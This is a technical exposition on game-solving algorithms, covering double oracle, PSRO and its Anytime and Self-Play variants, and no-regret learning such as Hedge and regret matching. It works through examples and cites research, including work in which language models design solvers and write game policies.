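The stopping rule is sound because a pair of strategies is an equilibrium of the whole game if neither player can do better by switching to any other strategy in it. The algorithm must stop in a finite game because every iteration before the last adds at least one new pure strategy.

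In the four-action game, starting from rock, double oracle needs three additions.

| Population | Equilibrium of the restricted game | Its exploitability | Best response in the whole game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Always rock | 1 | Paper |
| Rock, paper | Always paper | 1 | Scissors |
| Rock, paper, scissors | A third each | ¼ | Fourth action |
| All four | Always the fourth | 0 | None is better |

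Double oracle produces the same sequence of strategies as iterated best response until its population contains rock, paper and scissors. It then trains against an even mixture of the three instead of scissors alone. Once it has the fourth action, it gives the other three no weight, so its final strategy is an exact equilibrium.

The second row shows a weakness of the restricted game's equilibrium, which protects a player only against strategies already in the population. When the population is rock and paper, the equilibrium is always-paper, because nobody can play scissors in the restricted game. Always-paper is exploitable for 1 in the full game, whereas a mixture of one third rock and two thirds paper is exploitable for only ⅓.

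Exploitability can rise during the run. Suppose rock-paper-scissors has a fourth action that loses 0.1 to each of the other three. A player who starts with that action is exploitable for 0.1. If the first best response is rock, the next equilibrium is to always play rock, which is exploitable for 1. Exploitability falls to zero only when all three ordinary actions are present, so a run stopped early may end with a worse strategy than it started with. Anytime PSRO, a later variant, is meant to prevent such increases.

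### Games that make double oracle slow

Double oracle adds only pure strategies, so it has to find every pure strategy that the equilibrium needs. Zhang and Sandholm's *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* illustrates this with a game in which player 1 chooses a string of $k$ bits and player 2 tries to guess it. In equilibrium both players choose evenly among all $2^k$ strings, so an exact solution takes exponentially many iterations. An approximate solution takes far fewer. After about $2t$ iterations both populations hold the same $t$ strings, and an even mixture of them is within about $1/t$ of equilibrium.

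Their main example is harder to excuse, because its equilibrium is pure. Two players each name a number from 0 to $n-1$. The larger number wins 1 point, or 2 points if it is larger by exactly 1. The only equilibrium is for both to name $n-1$.

Suppose the population contains the numbers from 0 to 5. Naming 6 or 7 beats all of them, but 6 earns the extra point against 5. The best response is therefore never more than one above the largest number found so far, so a run that starts from 0 climbs one number at a time and takes $n-1$ additions to reach the top. Exploitability stays at 2, the largest payoff in the game, until the last addition. Iterated best response climbs at the same speed, so solving the restricted game has no advantage here.

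Taking about $n$ iterations to solve a game with $n$ actions is a serious problem in sequential games, because even a short one can have an enormous number of strategies. If the players name the number in binary, one bit per turn and without seeing each other's bits, the number of states grows only in proportion to the number of turns $k$, while $n=2^k$. With 20 turns there are about a million numbers. Zhang and Sandholm prove that double oracle then takes a number of iterations proportional to $2^k$ on average from a random start, even to get within a constant distance of equilibrium. The result doesn't depend on how ties are broken, because every restricted equilibrium and every best response is unique.

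Similar bounds hold for simpler kinds of game if double oracle always breaks ties between best responses in the worst way. For example, if the larger number wins 1 point whatever the margin, every number above 5 is a best response to 5, and double oracle is slow only if it keeps choosing the smallest of them. Adding a response only if it gains at least some minimum amount doesn't help in the original game, where each new number gains 2 points.

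Zhang and Sandholm note that in practice double oracle tends to reach strong play within tens or hundreds of iterations, even in games too large to enumerate. The larger-number game is slow because its payoffs reward the smallest possible improvement. Parts of real games may be like this, but probably not the whole range from weak to strong play. Some variants also have better guarantees. Sequence-form and extensive-form double oracle need a number of iterations at most polynomial in the size of the game tree, and Self-Play PSRO adds mixed strategies to the population as well as pure ones.

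### Policy-space response oracles

In a game like StarCraft nobody can compute an exact best response or an exact payoff. Policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, replaces both with estimates. Lanctot and colleagues start each player with a policy that moves at random, and then repeat these steps:

1. Play the stored policies against each other and record the average payoff of each pairing in a table.
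2. Turn the table into a meta-strategy for each player, which is a probability distribution over that player's stored policies.
3. Train a new policy for each player by reinforcement learning against opponents drawn from the meta-strategy.
4. Add the new policies to the population.

The rule used in step 2 is called the meta-strategy solver. Iterated best response, fictitious play and double oracle each correspond to a different rule, and much of the research on PSRO consists of looking for better ones.

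The estimates weaken the guarantees of double oracle, since reinforcement learning may miss an improvement that exists. The table also takes much more simulation to fill with more than two players. *Regularization for Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Wang and Wellman, 2023) reports three-player experiments in which fifty policies per player make 125,000 combinations, each with payoffs estimated from 1,000 samples. A search that simulated only the combinations needed to confirm an equilibrium skipped about 10% of the combinations.

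### Overfitting to the current equilibrium

Lanctot and colleagues argue that a best response to the exact equilibrium of the table overfits, meaning it beats the policies in the mixture but learns nothing about playing against others. Schmid's game of perfect information is a small example. In this game, player 2 should answer left with *b* and right with *d*. Suppose player 1's population contains both moves and player 2's only plan is "*b* and *c*". In the equilibrium of the restricted game, player 1 always goes right, so "*a* and *d*" is a best response even though *a* loses against left.

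If the meta-strategy keeps even a 5% chance of going left, the only best response is "*b* and *d*", which is optimal play. Lanctot and colleagues propose a solver, projected replicator dynamics, that applies this idea by never letting the probability of any stored policy fall below a minimum. It searches for an equilibrium of the table by repeatedly shifting probability towards the policies that earn more than average.

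Wang and Wellman instead regularise by stopping the search early. Their solver, regularised replicator dynamics, starts from equal weights on all stored policies and stops once the players' total gain from switching to another stored policy falls below a threshold. The resulting meta-strategy lies between fictitious play's equal weights and double oracle's exact equilibrium.

Stopping early reduced exploitability much faster than fictitious play, double oracle or projected replicator dynamics in Leduc poker, a small game with six cards and two rounds of betting. Setting the threshold too high made the results worse, but every threshold tested still beat double oracle. Stopping early was also faster than fictitious play and double oracle on simplified models of Hex, Connect Four, misère tic-tac-toe and Go on a 4×4 board.

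Wang and Wellman argue that the early-stopped mixture is a worse solution of the restricted game but a better one of the whole game. They measured how much a player could gain by switching to any strategy in the whole game, and this gain was much lower for the early-stopped mixture throughout the Leduc run. A new policy therefore trains against an opponent that is harder to exploit.

The explanation has limits. In an extreme test of it, training each new policy against whichever mixture of the population was hardest to exploit in the whole game gave worse results. That mixture may hardly change from one iteration to the next, which would make the new policies too similar to each other. A good training opponent has to be fairly strong and keep changing. Some solvers reward differences between policies directly.

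Regularisation doesn't help with every slow game. In the larger-number game, an even mixture of 0 to 5 still makes 6 the best response, because 6 is the only number that earns the extra point against 5. Adding a strategy that no best response produces would help there. Wang and Wellman cite Schvartzman and Wellman, who found cases where double oracle was so slow that adding random strategies sped it up substantially.

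### Iterated best response and fictitious play in Diplomacy

*Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020) compared iterated best response with two versions of fictitious play in a large game, the board game Diplomacy. Seven players command armies on a map of Europe and all move at the same time. In the no-press version, they can't talk to each other. Predictable players are easy to counter, so good play needs randomness.

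All the agents started as neural networks that imitated human games. In each iteration, an agent sampled possible moves in each position, half of them from the original network. It tested each move against a sample of the opponents' moves and chose the best. A new network then learned to imitate those choices.

The three methods differed in how the opponents chose their moves and what the network imitated. In iterated best response, the opponents used the latest network. In the first version of fictitious play, the network learned to imitate the average of all past responses, and the opponents used that network. In the second, the network imitated only the newest response, and the opponents used a past version of the network picked at random.

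In the tests, one agent played against six copies of another. An agent as strong as its opponents should score about one seventh (14.3%). The six copies have a slight advantage because they come from the same training run and are used to each other.

| Single agent | Six of the first fictitious-play version | Six from iterated best response | Six of the second fictitious-play version |
|---|---|---|---|
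| Fictitious play, first version | 13.4% | 7.0% | 6.1% |
| Iterated best response | 12.6% | 13.6% | 12.6% |
| Fictitious play, second version | 13.5% | 15.3% | 13.5% |

The second version of fictitious play was the strongest, but iterated best response came close and easily beat the first version. Anthony and colleagues point out that the first version's network must keep imitating old, possibly weaker responses after stronger ones are available.

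Iterated best response didn't cycle either. Nearly every version in its run beat all the earlier ones. The researchers attribute this to the random sampling, which made each response noisy. In a small version of Colonel Blotto, where they could compute exact best responses, iterated best response did badly with exact responses and much better with sampled ones. The human-like starting point probably helped too, since it supplied varied moves that the agents didn't have to discover.

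The results provide little information about worst-case play. The strongest exploiting agent that the researchers found won 48% of its games against six copies of a trained agent. Robinson's theorem doesn't apply to seven-player games, so neither version of fictitious play was guaranteed to reach an equilibrium.

### Language models as designers and as oracles

A meta-strategy solver is a short program, so a language model can write one. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve for this in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*. AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly edits a program and keeps the versions that score best. The starting program gave all stored policies equal weight. The score was exploitability after a fixed number of PSRO iterations on four small games, including versions of poker and liar's dice.

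The search produced a complicated solver. The researchers removed its parts one at a time and found that two of them slightly worsened results on games outside the training set. These were a blend with the best pure strategy and a schedule that changed the settings over time. The language model had fitted both to the four training games.

They then wrote a simpler solver, Projection Matching. For each stored policy, it takes the payoff against the opponents' current mixture, subtracts the unweighted average payoff of all stored policies, and adds the difference to a running total. It then plays the policies with positive totals in proportion to those totals. It repeats this more times as the population grows and outputs the average mixture over all repeats. On the test games, its exploitability was typically about 13% lower than that of the complicated solver.

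Both solvers ranked in the top three on all 18 games after 100 iterations, compared with five standard rules, including equal weights, exact equilibrium and projected replicator dynamics. The experiments used exact best responses and games small enough to measure exploitability exactly, so they don't show how well the solvers would work with policies learned by reinforcement learning. The solvers also come from a single run of the search.

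A language model can also carry out step 3 of PSRO by writing the new policy. In *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026), the model reads the code of the opponents in the current meta-strategy, or a summary of it, and writes a program to beat them. In some versions, it revises the program after seeing how it scores.

The main test was rock-paper-scissors repeated for 1,000 throws, where a program can look for patterns in the opponent's play. The best response to a mixture of such programs first has to identify which one it is facing. After 20 iterations, the researchers tested the resulting mixture against 43 hand-written programs, most of them from past competitions. The scores below are wins minus losses per match.

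| How the responses were produced | Average score against the 43 programs | Loss to the worst opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, one attempt | 130 | 67 |
| Language model, revising after feedback | 160 | 38 |
| Language model, evolutionary search | 51 | 25 |
| Neural network trained by reinforcement learning | −109 | 423 |

The most thorough search gave the lowest worst-case loss but also the smallest winnings against weak opponents. Hennes and colleagues explain that weak policies lose weight in the equilibrium as the population improves, so a good best response gains little from learning to exploit them.

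The neural-network version did far worse than a random player, who would score about 0 in both columns. Its 20 responses evidently covered too little of the game. The language model had an advantage unrelated to PSRO, because it had already learned a good deal about how people write rock-paper-scissors programs. Even so, an earlier agent that used a no-regret method and no language model did better overall than any of the language-model versions, averaging 165 against the same programs and losing at most 16.

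## Mixing by no-regret learning

Fictitious play and double oracle build mixed strategies by combining many best responses, most of them pure. A no-regret learner starts with a mixed strategy and adjusts it slightly after every round. Its average strategy approaches equilibrium even against an opponent who best-responds to it every time.

### Regret

Suppose a learner plays $T$ rounds, using the mixed strategy $x_t$ in round $t$ against an opponent who uses $y_t$. The learner's regret is

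$$R_T=\max_i\sum_{t=1}^{T}u(i,y_t)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}u(x_t,y_t).$$

The first sum is what the learner would have earned by always playing the single action that was best in hindsight. If an opponent in rock-paper-scissors has played rock five times and paper and scissors twice each, always playing paper would have earned 5 − 2 = 3. A learner who earned 1 over those nine rounds has a regret of 2. A learning rule is no-regret if $R_T/T$ goes to zero whatever the opponent does.

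Fictitious play, in which the learner always best-responds to the opponent's past play, does not guarantee that average regret goes to zero. In matching pennies, the learner wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 otherwise. An opponent who knows the learner's rule can predict the learner's next side and show the other, so the learner loses all $T$ rounds. The opponent must have shown one side at least half the time, and always showing that side would have earned the learner at least 0. The learner's regret is therefore at least $T$, so its average regret is at least 1 however long they play.

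Hazan and Koren (2015), in *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning*, explain that the regret of this rule grows with the number of times the best action so far changes. In the example, only two actions are ever the best so far, but they keep replacing each other. Any other deterministic rule would fail too, since the opponent could predict it just as easily.

Robinson's theorem still holds because it covers the case where both players use fictitious play, so each responds to the other's past moves and neither anticipates the other's next one. Lazarsfeld, Sim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* that the players' total regret then grows more slowly than $T$ in every zero-sum game.

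### Hedge and regret matching

Hedge is another name for exponential weights, the rule that drifted towards a pure strategy against a frozen opponent in an earlier section. With step size $\eta$, the probability of action $i$ in the next round is

$$x_{i,t+1}=\frac{e^{\eta U_{i,t}}}{\sum_j e^{\eta U_{j,t}}},\qquad U_{i,t}=\sum_{s\le t}u(i,y_s).$$

Low regret requires this drift when the opponent never changes, because the best single action in hindsight is then a best response. Hedge keeps mixing only if the opponent changes in ways that keep the actions' total payoffs close together.

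If payoffs span a range of $L$ and there are $n$ actions, Hedge guarantees

$$R_T\le\frac{\ln n}{\eta}+\frac{T L^2\eta}{8}.$$

The proof uses the sum $W=\sum_i e^{\eta U_i}$, which starts at $n$ and ends no lower than $e^{\eta\max_i U_i}$, so $\ln W$ grows by at least $\eta\max_i U_i-\ln n$ in total. By Hoeffding's lemma, it grows by at most $\eta\,u(x_t,y_t)+\eta^2L^2/8$ in round $t$. Summing this upper limit over all rounds, comparing it with the lower limit and dividing by $\eta$ gives the bound.

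The first term is the cost of starting without knowing which action is best, and it shrinks as the step size grows. The second is the cost of reacting to every round, and it grows with the step size. The choice $\eta=\sqrt{8\ln n/T}/L$ balances them and gives

$$R_T\le L\sqrt{\frac{T\ln n}{2}}.$$

For payoffs between 0 and 1, the regret bound is $\sqrt{(T\ln n)/2}$, where $T$ is the number of rounds and $n$ the number of actions. *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) restates this bound from Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's textbook. The bound grows as $\sqrt T$, so average regret shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt T$. The number of actions has little effect because the bound depends only on its logarithm.

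This step size requires knowing $T$ in advance. *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi* (2010) shows that a step size that shrinks as $1/\sqrt t$ removes this requirement but makes the bound about 41% larger.

Regret matching needs no step size. After each round, the learner adds to each action's running total what that action would have earned minus what the learner's mixture earned. It then plays the actions with positive totals in proportion to those totals, or mixes evenly over all actions if no total is positive.

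Suppose a learner in rock-paper-scissors starts with an even mixture and the opponent plays rock. The mixture earned 0, so the regret totals for rock, paper and scissors are 0, 1 and −1, and the learner plays paper next. If the opponent now plays scissors, the learner earns −1, while rock would have earned 1 and scissors 0. The totals become 2, 1 and 0, so in round 3 the learner plays rock two thirds of the time and paper one third. Fictitious play would choose rock for certain at that point.

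*Simultaneous AlphaZero* (2025), which uses regret matching inside a game-playing search, states that regret matching's average regret shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$, like Hedge's. A popular variant, regret matching+, resets negative regret totals to zero after every round, so an action that did badly early on can be played again sooner.

### When both players have low regret

In a zero-sum game, two players with low regret have average strategies close to equilibrium. Write $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ for the averages of the strategies they used over $T$ rounds. The payoff of a fixed action against a series of opponents, averaged over the rounds, equals its payoff against the average opponent. The two players' regrets are therefore

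$$R^1_T=T\max_x u(x,\bar y)-\sum_t u(x_t,y_t),\qquad R^2_T=\sum_t u(x_t,y_t)-T\min_y u(\bar x,y).$$

The sums cancel when the regrets are added, which leaves

$$\max_x u(x,\bar y)-\min_y u(\bar x,y)=\frac{R^1_T+R^2_T}{T}.$$

The left side is twice the exploitability of the average pair, as defined by the halved formula. *Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence* (2025) stresses that convergence depends on the sum of the regrets, so one player's regret can be large if the other's is sufficiently negative. If both players' average regrets are at most $\epsilon$, neither can gain more than $2\epsilon$ by deviating from its average strategy.

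In the uneven-stakes game, payoffs run from −2 to 2, so $L=4$. With three actions and 10,000 rounds, each player's regret under Hedge is at most $4\sqrt{10{,}000\times\ln 3/2}\approx 296$, so the average pair's exploitability is at most 0.03, compared with ⅓ for the average of iterated best response.

Convergence can be faster when both players follow the scheme. *Optimal Regret Lower Bounds in Matrix Games* (2026) reports that suitable algorithms bring the average strategies to equilibrium at a rate of $\log(mn)/T$, where $m$ and $n$ are the players' numbers of actions. Halving the error then takes about twice as many rounds instead of four times as many.

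These results concern average strategies. The strategy at the end of training may not be close to equilibrium, although *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms* (2026) proves that the played strategies themselves converge for some variants in which the players take turns updating.

### When the opponent always best-responds

Now let only one player learn. In every round, the opponent looks at the learner's current mixture, though not at the action drawn from it, and plays a best response. Write $v$ for the value of the game. Then

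$$\min_y u(\bar x,y)\;\ge\;\frac1T\sum_t\min_y u(x_t,y)\;=\;\frac1T\sum_t u(x_t,y_t)\;=\;\max_i u(i,\bar y)-\frac{R_T}{T}\;\ge\;v-\frac{R_T}{T}.$$

The first inequality holds because an opponent who must choose one reply to the whole sequence does no better than one who chooses a fresh reply each round. The first equality holds because the opponent best-responds, and the second is the definition of regret. The last inequality holds because some action earns at least the value of the game against any fixed mixture. A worst-case opponent playing against the learner's average strategy can therefore win at most $R_T/T$ more than the value of the game.

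The opponent's average strategy is also nearly optimal. The opponent is best-responding, so the learner never earns more than $v$ in a round. No action can therefore have averaged more than $v+R_T/T$ against the opponent's plays. The average of those plays is close to an equilibrium mixture, even if each play is pure.

*Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* (2019) credits this way of solving games to Freund and Schapire's work of 1999. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) explains that a player who knows the other's strategy and best-responds to it has no positive regret, so the opponent adds nothing to the bound. The bound therefore depends on the number of the learner's actions but not the opponent's. This argument requires an exact best response each round. If the responses fall short of the best by up to $\delta$, the same argument adds $\delta$ to the bound.

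In the uneven-stakes game, if a Hedge learner plays a best-responder for 10,000 rounds, the learner's average strategy loses at most 0.03 a round to any opponent. The bound is 0.3 after 100 rounds and 0.003 after a million. So a best-responding opponent does no harm when the learner mixes. Iterated best response cycles because the learner also switches to a pure best response, which gives the opponent a new pure strategy to exploit each time.

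Matching pennies is a simple example. Suppose the learner uses Hedge with a step size of 0.1 and starts at ½ heads, and the opponent shows tails whenever its two choices are tied. After the opponent shows tails, the learner's probability of heads drops to 0.45. The opponent now does better by showing heads, which brings the learner back to ½, and the two steps repeat. The learner's average strategy plays heads with probability 0.475, and an opponent can win an average of 0.05 a round against it.

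The bound also gives 0.05 here in the long run, because $L=2$ and $L^2\eta/8=0.05$. Cutting the step size from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces the loss to 0.005. With the larger step size, the learner loses 0.05 a round on average during training and never has a winning streak, so its score against the training opponent is a poor measure of progress.

### Best responses with noise

A learner can also get the effect of Hedge by adding random noise $z_i$ to the total payoff $U_i$ of each action and then choosing an ordinary best response, the action with the highest sum. Each $z_i$ is an independent draw from the Gumbel distribution with scale $\beta$, under which a draw falls below $z$ with probability $e^{-e^{-z/\beta}}$.

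Taking $e^{-(U_i+z_i)/\beta}$ turns each noisy total into a random waiting time, and the highest total into the shortest wait. These waiting times follow exponential distributions with rates $e^{U_i/\beta}$. When several such clocks run at once, each goes off first with probability proportional to its rate, so the learner plays action $i$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{U_i/\beta}}{\sum_j e^{U_j/\beta}}.$$

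Adding Gumbel noise of scale $\beta$ to each action's total payoff and playing the action with the highest result is equivalent to Hedge with $\eta=1/\beta$. After 11 rounds of fictitious play in the uneven-stakes game, the totals for rock, paper and scissors were −2, 1 and 0, so the next play had to be paper. With Gumbel noise of scale 2, the learner plays paper 55% of the time, scissors 33% and rock 12%. Each choice is still a pure best response to the noisy totals, but an opponent can no longer predict it with certainty.

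*Stochastic Approximation, Cooperative Dynamics and Supermodular Games* (2010) traces stochastic fictitious play to Fudenberg and Kreps in 1993. They drew on John Harsanyi's earlier idea that small random changes in players' payoffs can account for mixed strategies.

Dziwoki and Horčík (2026), in *Perturbing Best Responses in Zero-Sum Games*, use the link with Hedge to bound how long stochastic fictitious play takes. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and neither player has more than $n$ strategies, it needs on the order of $\log n/\epsilon^2$ expected rounds to bring the two players' combined gain from switching strategies below $\epsilon$. They run the method for $\left((2+\sqrt{2\ln n})/\epsilon\right)^2$ rounds, prove that this succeeds at least half the time, and repeat if it fails. For $\epsilon=0.1$, one run takes about 3,300 rounds with a thousand strategies and about 5,300 with a million.

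They also add noise to the best responses in double oracle. In the version of the larger-number game where any larger number wins 1 point, double oracle is slow only if it breaks ties badly. Uniform noise between −½ and ½ is too small to make a losing number look better than a winning one, so it only breaks ties at random among the winning numbers. Each pick halves the remaining distance to the top on average, so the expected number of rounds is at most $1+4\ln n$, or about 56 for a million numbers.

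Noise also works in the harder version, where winning by exactly 1 scores 2 points. Uniform noise between −1 and 1 often makes one of the many wins worth 1 point score higher than the single win worth 2, so the learner skips ahead instead of moving up one step. On average, each response removes at least a quarter of the remaining distance, so the number of rounds is again on the order of $\log n$.

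In random games, however, noise didn't speed up double oracle, and too much of it slowed the method down. Dziwoki and Horčík think this is to be expected, because best responses in random games are already scattered. Noise did help in Colonel Blotto with five areas and in the finger-guessing game Morra. They have no proof that noisy double oracle is fast in general.

The noise also takes extra computation, because perturbing every strategy's payoff means going through all the strategies, which best-response methods are meant to avoid. In games with an internal structure, one can instead perturb the rewards along the way. Dziwoki and Horčík tried this in a game where one player looks for the lowest-cost path across a grid and the other multiplies the cost of one edge by 10. They perturbed the edge costs before each search and left the search itself unchanged. This noise doesn't match the theory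 exactly, but it reduced the number of rounds as the grid grew.

### The limits of exact best responses

Hedge updates a weight for every pure strategy in every round, which is impossible in a game with 2¹⁰⁰ of them. Hazan and Koren asked whether computing best responses quickly could replace these updates. In their model, each player has $N$ strategies, and an algorithm can get either the payoff of any pair of strategies or a best response to any mixture in constant time.

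Even with this help, no algorithm can, with probability above ⅔, get within ¼ of the value of every game with payoffs between 0 and 1 in much less than $\sqrt N$ time. *Smoothed Online Learning is as Easy as Statistical Learning* (2022) restates the limit as $\sqrt N/\log^3N$, up to a constant. The logarithm makes this limit uninformative for a million strategies, but for 2¹⁰⁰ strategies the limit is still more than a billion steps.

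The proof starts from the problem of finding a function's lowest point by moving between neighbouring points, which the mathematician David Aldous studied in 1983. Hazan and Koren turn it into a game where a best response reveals only a slightly better neighbour. As in the larger-number game, each best response is correct but moves the search only one step.

Their own algorithm nearly matches the limit, taking about $\sqrt N/\epsilon^2$ time. It samples about $\sqrt N$ strategies at random, one of which is probably near the end of the chain of improvements, and follows the best responses from there. The random strategies help in a way that best responses can't, which fits the earlier finding that adding random strategies to double oracle can speed it up.

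The limit may be weaker than it looks. The computer scientist Oded Goldreich notes in his comments on Hazan and Koren's paper that the limit applies to the total size of the questions, so a question about a mixture of 100 strategies counts as 100. Nobody had shown that it holds for the number of questions, though Dziwoki and Horčík cite it as a limit on rounds. The limit doesn't contradict Dziwoki and Horčík's own result, because a noisy best response uses information that an exact one doesn't provide.

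### Anytime PSRO

A designer can have the learner mix over a small population of policies instead of weighing every strategy, while the opponent can still play any strategy in the game. The guarantee against a best-responder suits this case because it doesn't depend on how many strategies the opponent has. With ten stored policies and payoffs between −1 and 1, 10,000 rounds of Hedge against exact best responses give an average mixture whose exploitability is within about 0.02 of the lowest that any mixture of those ten can achieve.

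*Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) builds on this to stop exploitability from rising during training, as it can in double oracle. In the paper's example, the second of three strategies beats the first by 1, the third beats the second by 2, and the first and third draw. A player who has only the first strategy can lose at most 1 a round. Double oracle adds the second and then always plays it, because it beats the first, and the worst-case loss rises to 2, against the third.

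The least exploitable mixture of the two strategies plays the first with probability ⅔ and the second with probability ⅓. It loses ⅔ to either the second or the third strategy, which is less than the loss at the start. In each iteration, anytime double oracle finds the least exploitable mixture of its current population and then adds a best response to that mixture. Its exploitability can't rise, because the old mixture is still available after the population grows.

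Anytime PSRO approximates the same idea with reinforcement learning. For each player, one iteration goes as follows:

1. Start with equal weights on the player's stored policies.
2. Train an opposing policy for a few steps towards a best response to the current mixture.
3. Update the mixture with a no-regret rule against that opposing policy.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, then add the trained policy to the opponent's population.

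In ordinary PSRO, the mixture stays fixed while the best response trains. Here both change during training, and the procedure uses the same number of training games as ordinary PSRO. If the best responses were exact, exploitability could rise by at most a small error from one iteration to the next. Reinforcement learning finds only approximate best responses, so in practice this bound is expected but not guaranteed.

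In random games with 500 actions, anytime double oracle did much better than double oracle. The clearest result with neural networks came from a hill-climbing game with continuous actions. Ordinary PSRO repeatedly became more exploitable during training and needed roughly 5 million games to get back to the exploitability of its random starting policy. Anytime PSRO's exploitability rarely rose and stayed lower throughout.

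The gains were smaller in Leduc poker with neural networks, where the two methods reached similar exploitability and the main difference was that Anytime PSRO's curve was smoother. With simpler learners, Anytime PSRO beat PSRO, but McAleer and colleagues say that both ended with far higher exploitability than counterfactual regret minimisation would reach. That method runs a regret minimiser in every situation of the game, which is feasible in Leduc because the game is small.

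McAleer, Lanier and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Optimal Policy Population Growth in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, tested a simple version of PSRO that outputs the least exploitable equilibrium it has found so far, so its result never gets worse. It did only slightly worse than Anytime PSRO. However, it has to measure exploitability at every iteration, which takes a lot of computation in a large game, and Anytime PSRO doesn't.

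### Self-Play PSRO

Anytime PSRO still adds one pure strategy at a time, and some equilibria need many. One test game has 50 actions in a ring, where each action beats the one before it, loses to the one after it and draws with the rest. If the population holds actions 1 to $k$, the only new action that beats any of them is $k+1$. The population can't support an equilibrium until it holds at least 49 of the 50 actions. Adding a single mixed strategy, such as an even mixture of all 50, would be enough.

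*Self-Play PSRO* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) therefore adds a mixed strategy as well as a best response in each iteration. The new strategy trains against the opponent's best response while that response is also training. The no-regret rule includes the new strategy in its mixture, so the opponent's best response has to adapt to it. At the end of the iteration, the average of all versions of the new strategy joins the population.

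Rock-paper-scissors shows why the average is mixed. Suppose the population holds rock and paper, initially with equal weights. The opponent learns paper, so the new strategy learns scissors and gains weight. The opponent then switches to rock, the new strategy switches to paper, and so on. The new strategy's average over the iteration includes all three actions.

The result is different if the population's mixture stays fixed. The equilibrium of the game restricted to rock and paper is always to play paper, so the opponent learns scissors and keeps playing it. The new strategy learns rock and keeps playing it, so its average is close to pure rock, which the population already has.

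The 2024 paper tests this difference directly, with a version called "Not Anytime" that trains against the fixed equilibrium of the restricted game.

| Method | Mixture the opponent trains against | Added each iteration |
|---|---|---|
| PSRO | Fixed equilibrium of the restricted game | A best response |
| Anytime PSRO | Moves by a no-regret rule | A best response |
| Self-Play PSRO | Moves by a no-regret rule and includes the new strategy | A best response and an averaged new strategy |
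| "Not Anytime" version | Fixed equilibrium of the restricted game | A best response and an averaged new strategy |

In small matrix games, "Not Anytime" did much worse than the full method. McAleer and colleagues attribute this to the static opponent, against which the new strategy tends to be pure. Averaging it then only produces another pure strategy, and the method doesn't explore the strategy space.

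The comparison was less one-sided with neural networks. "Not Anytime" did worse than Self-Play PSRO, and its exploitability at times rose sharply in small versions of Battleship and in rock-paper-scissors repeated four times. But it beat both PSRO and Anytime PSRO. An extra strategy evidently helps even when it comes from a chain of best responses to a fixed opponent.

Fixing the mixture changes both what the new strategy learns and the final mixture, which the researchers score, so the higher exploitability could come from either. McAleer and colleagues credit the new strategy and the no-regret rule together. The results fit the explanation that fixed opponents produce pure strategies, but a direct test would measure how mixed the new strategies were.

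In another comparison, the designers tested the effect of averaging by adding only the final version of the new strategy, which is a single pure policy, instead of its average. The algorithm still beat PSRO and Anytime PSRO in Liar's Dice, Battleship and repeated rock-paper-scissors, but did worse than it did with the average. So part of the gain came from having a second new strategy and part from that strategy being mixed.

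Self-Play PSRO's advantage was largest early in training. In Leduc poker, which has 9,457 states, and in similarly small games, it was far less exploitable than the other two methods from the first iteration. After five iterations of repeated rock-paper-scissors, the player's mixture put much more weight on the averaged strategies than on the best responses. Each iteration with the simpler learners used about 800,000 training games and 20,000 mixture updates, in 600 alternating batches.

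The order can reverse later in training, when Self-Play PSRO tends to level off at a higher exploitability than Anytime PSRO because its no-regret rule has more strategies to weigh and one of them keeps changing. In some matrix games, PSRO and "Not Anytime" also ended with lower exploitability than Self-Play PSRO, since they solve the restricted game exactly. Nothing guarantees that the averaged strategy is near an equilibrium, and training it takes extra computation. McAleer and colleagues suggest switching to Anytime PSRO after some iterations, but they have no rule for when to switch.

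## Keeping the current policy mixed by regularisation

The guarantees for no-regret learners cover only their average strategies, and more training may take the latest strategy further from equilibrium.

Two Hedge learners playing matching pennies can circle the equilibrium in ever wider laps. Player 1 wins if the coins match. Suppose each player sees the other's exact probabilities, both use a step size of 0.1, and player 1 starts at 51% heads and player 2 at 50%. Player 2 shifts towards tails, player 1 follows, player 2 turns back towards heads, and the pair completes a lap about every 63 rounds. Each step overshoots slightly, so each lap is about 37% wider than the one before. After ten laps, player 1's probability of heads swings between roughly 30% and 70%, although its average over time is still close to 50%. With a step size of 0.01, the laps still widen, but by only about 3% each.

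### Why mixed equilibria don't hold learners in place

The problem extends well beyond matching pennies. *No-Regret Learning and Mixed Nash Equilibria* (Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues, 2020) studies follow-the-regularised-leader rules, such as Hedge, in continuous time. It proves that in almost all finite games, with any number of players, only strict equilibria are stable and attracting, meaning that play which starts nearby stays nearby and converges to the equilibrium. An equilibrium is strict if every player has exactly one best response to the others, so a strict equilibrium is always pure.

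The proof tracks the total payoff each action would have earned so far, rather than the action probabilities. A small cloud of starting totals may stretch and bend as its points evolve, but its volume never changes. An attracting equilibrium that used every action would shrink that volume, so no such equilibrium can exist. Equilibria that mix over only some of the actions need a longer argument.

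Muthukumar, Phade and Sahai (2020), in *On the Impossibility of Convergence of Mixed Strategies with No-Regret Learning*, reach a similar conclusion for learners that see only the moves the opponent actually plays. They study two-player games in which each player has two actions and every equilibrium is fully mixed. The learner bases its strategy on the average of the opponent's past moves, and its regret grows no faster than $\sqrt T$, the best possible rate. Even if the opponent plays its equilibrium mixture in every round, the learner's mixture has a positive probability of never converging.

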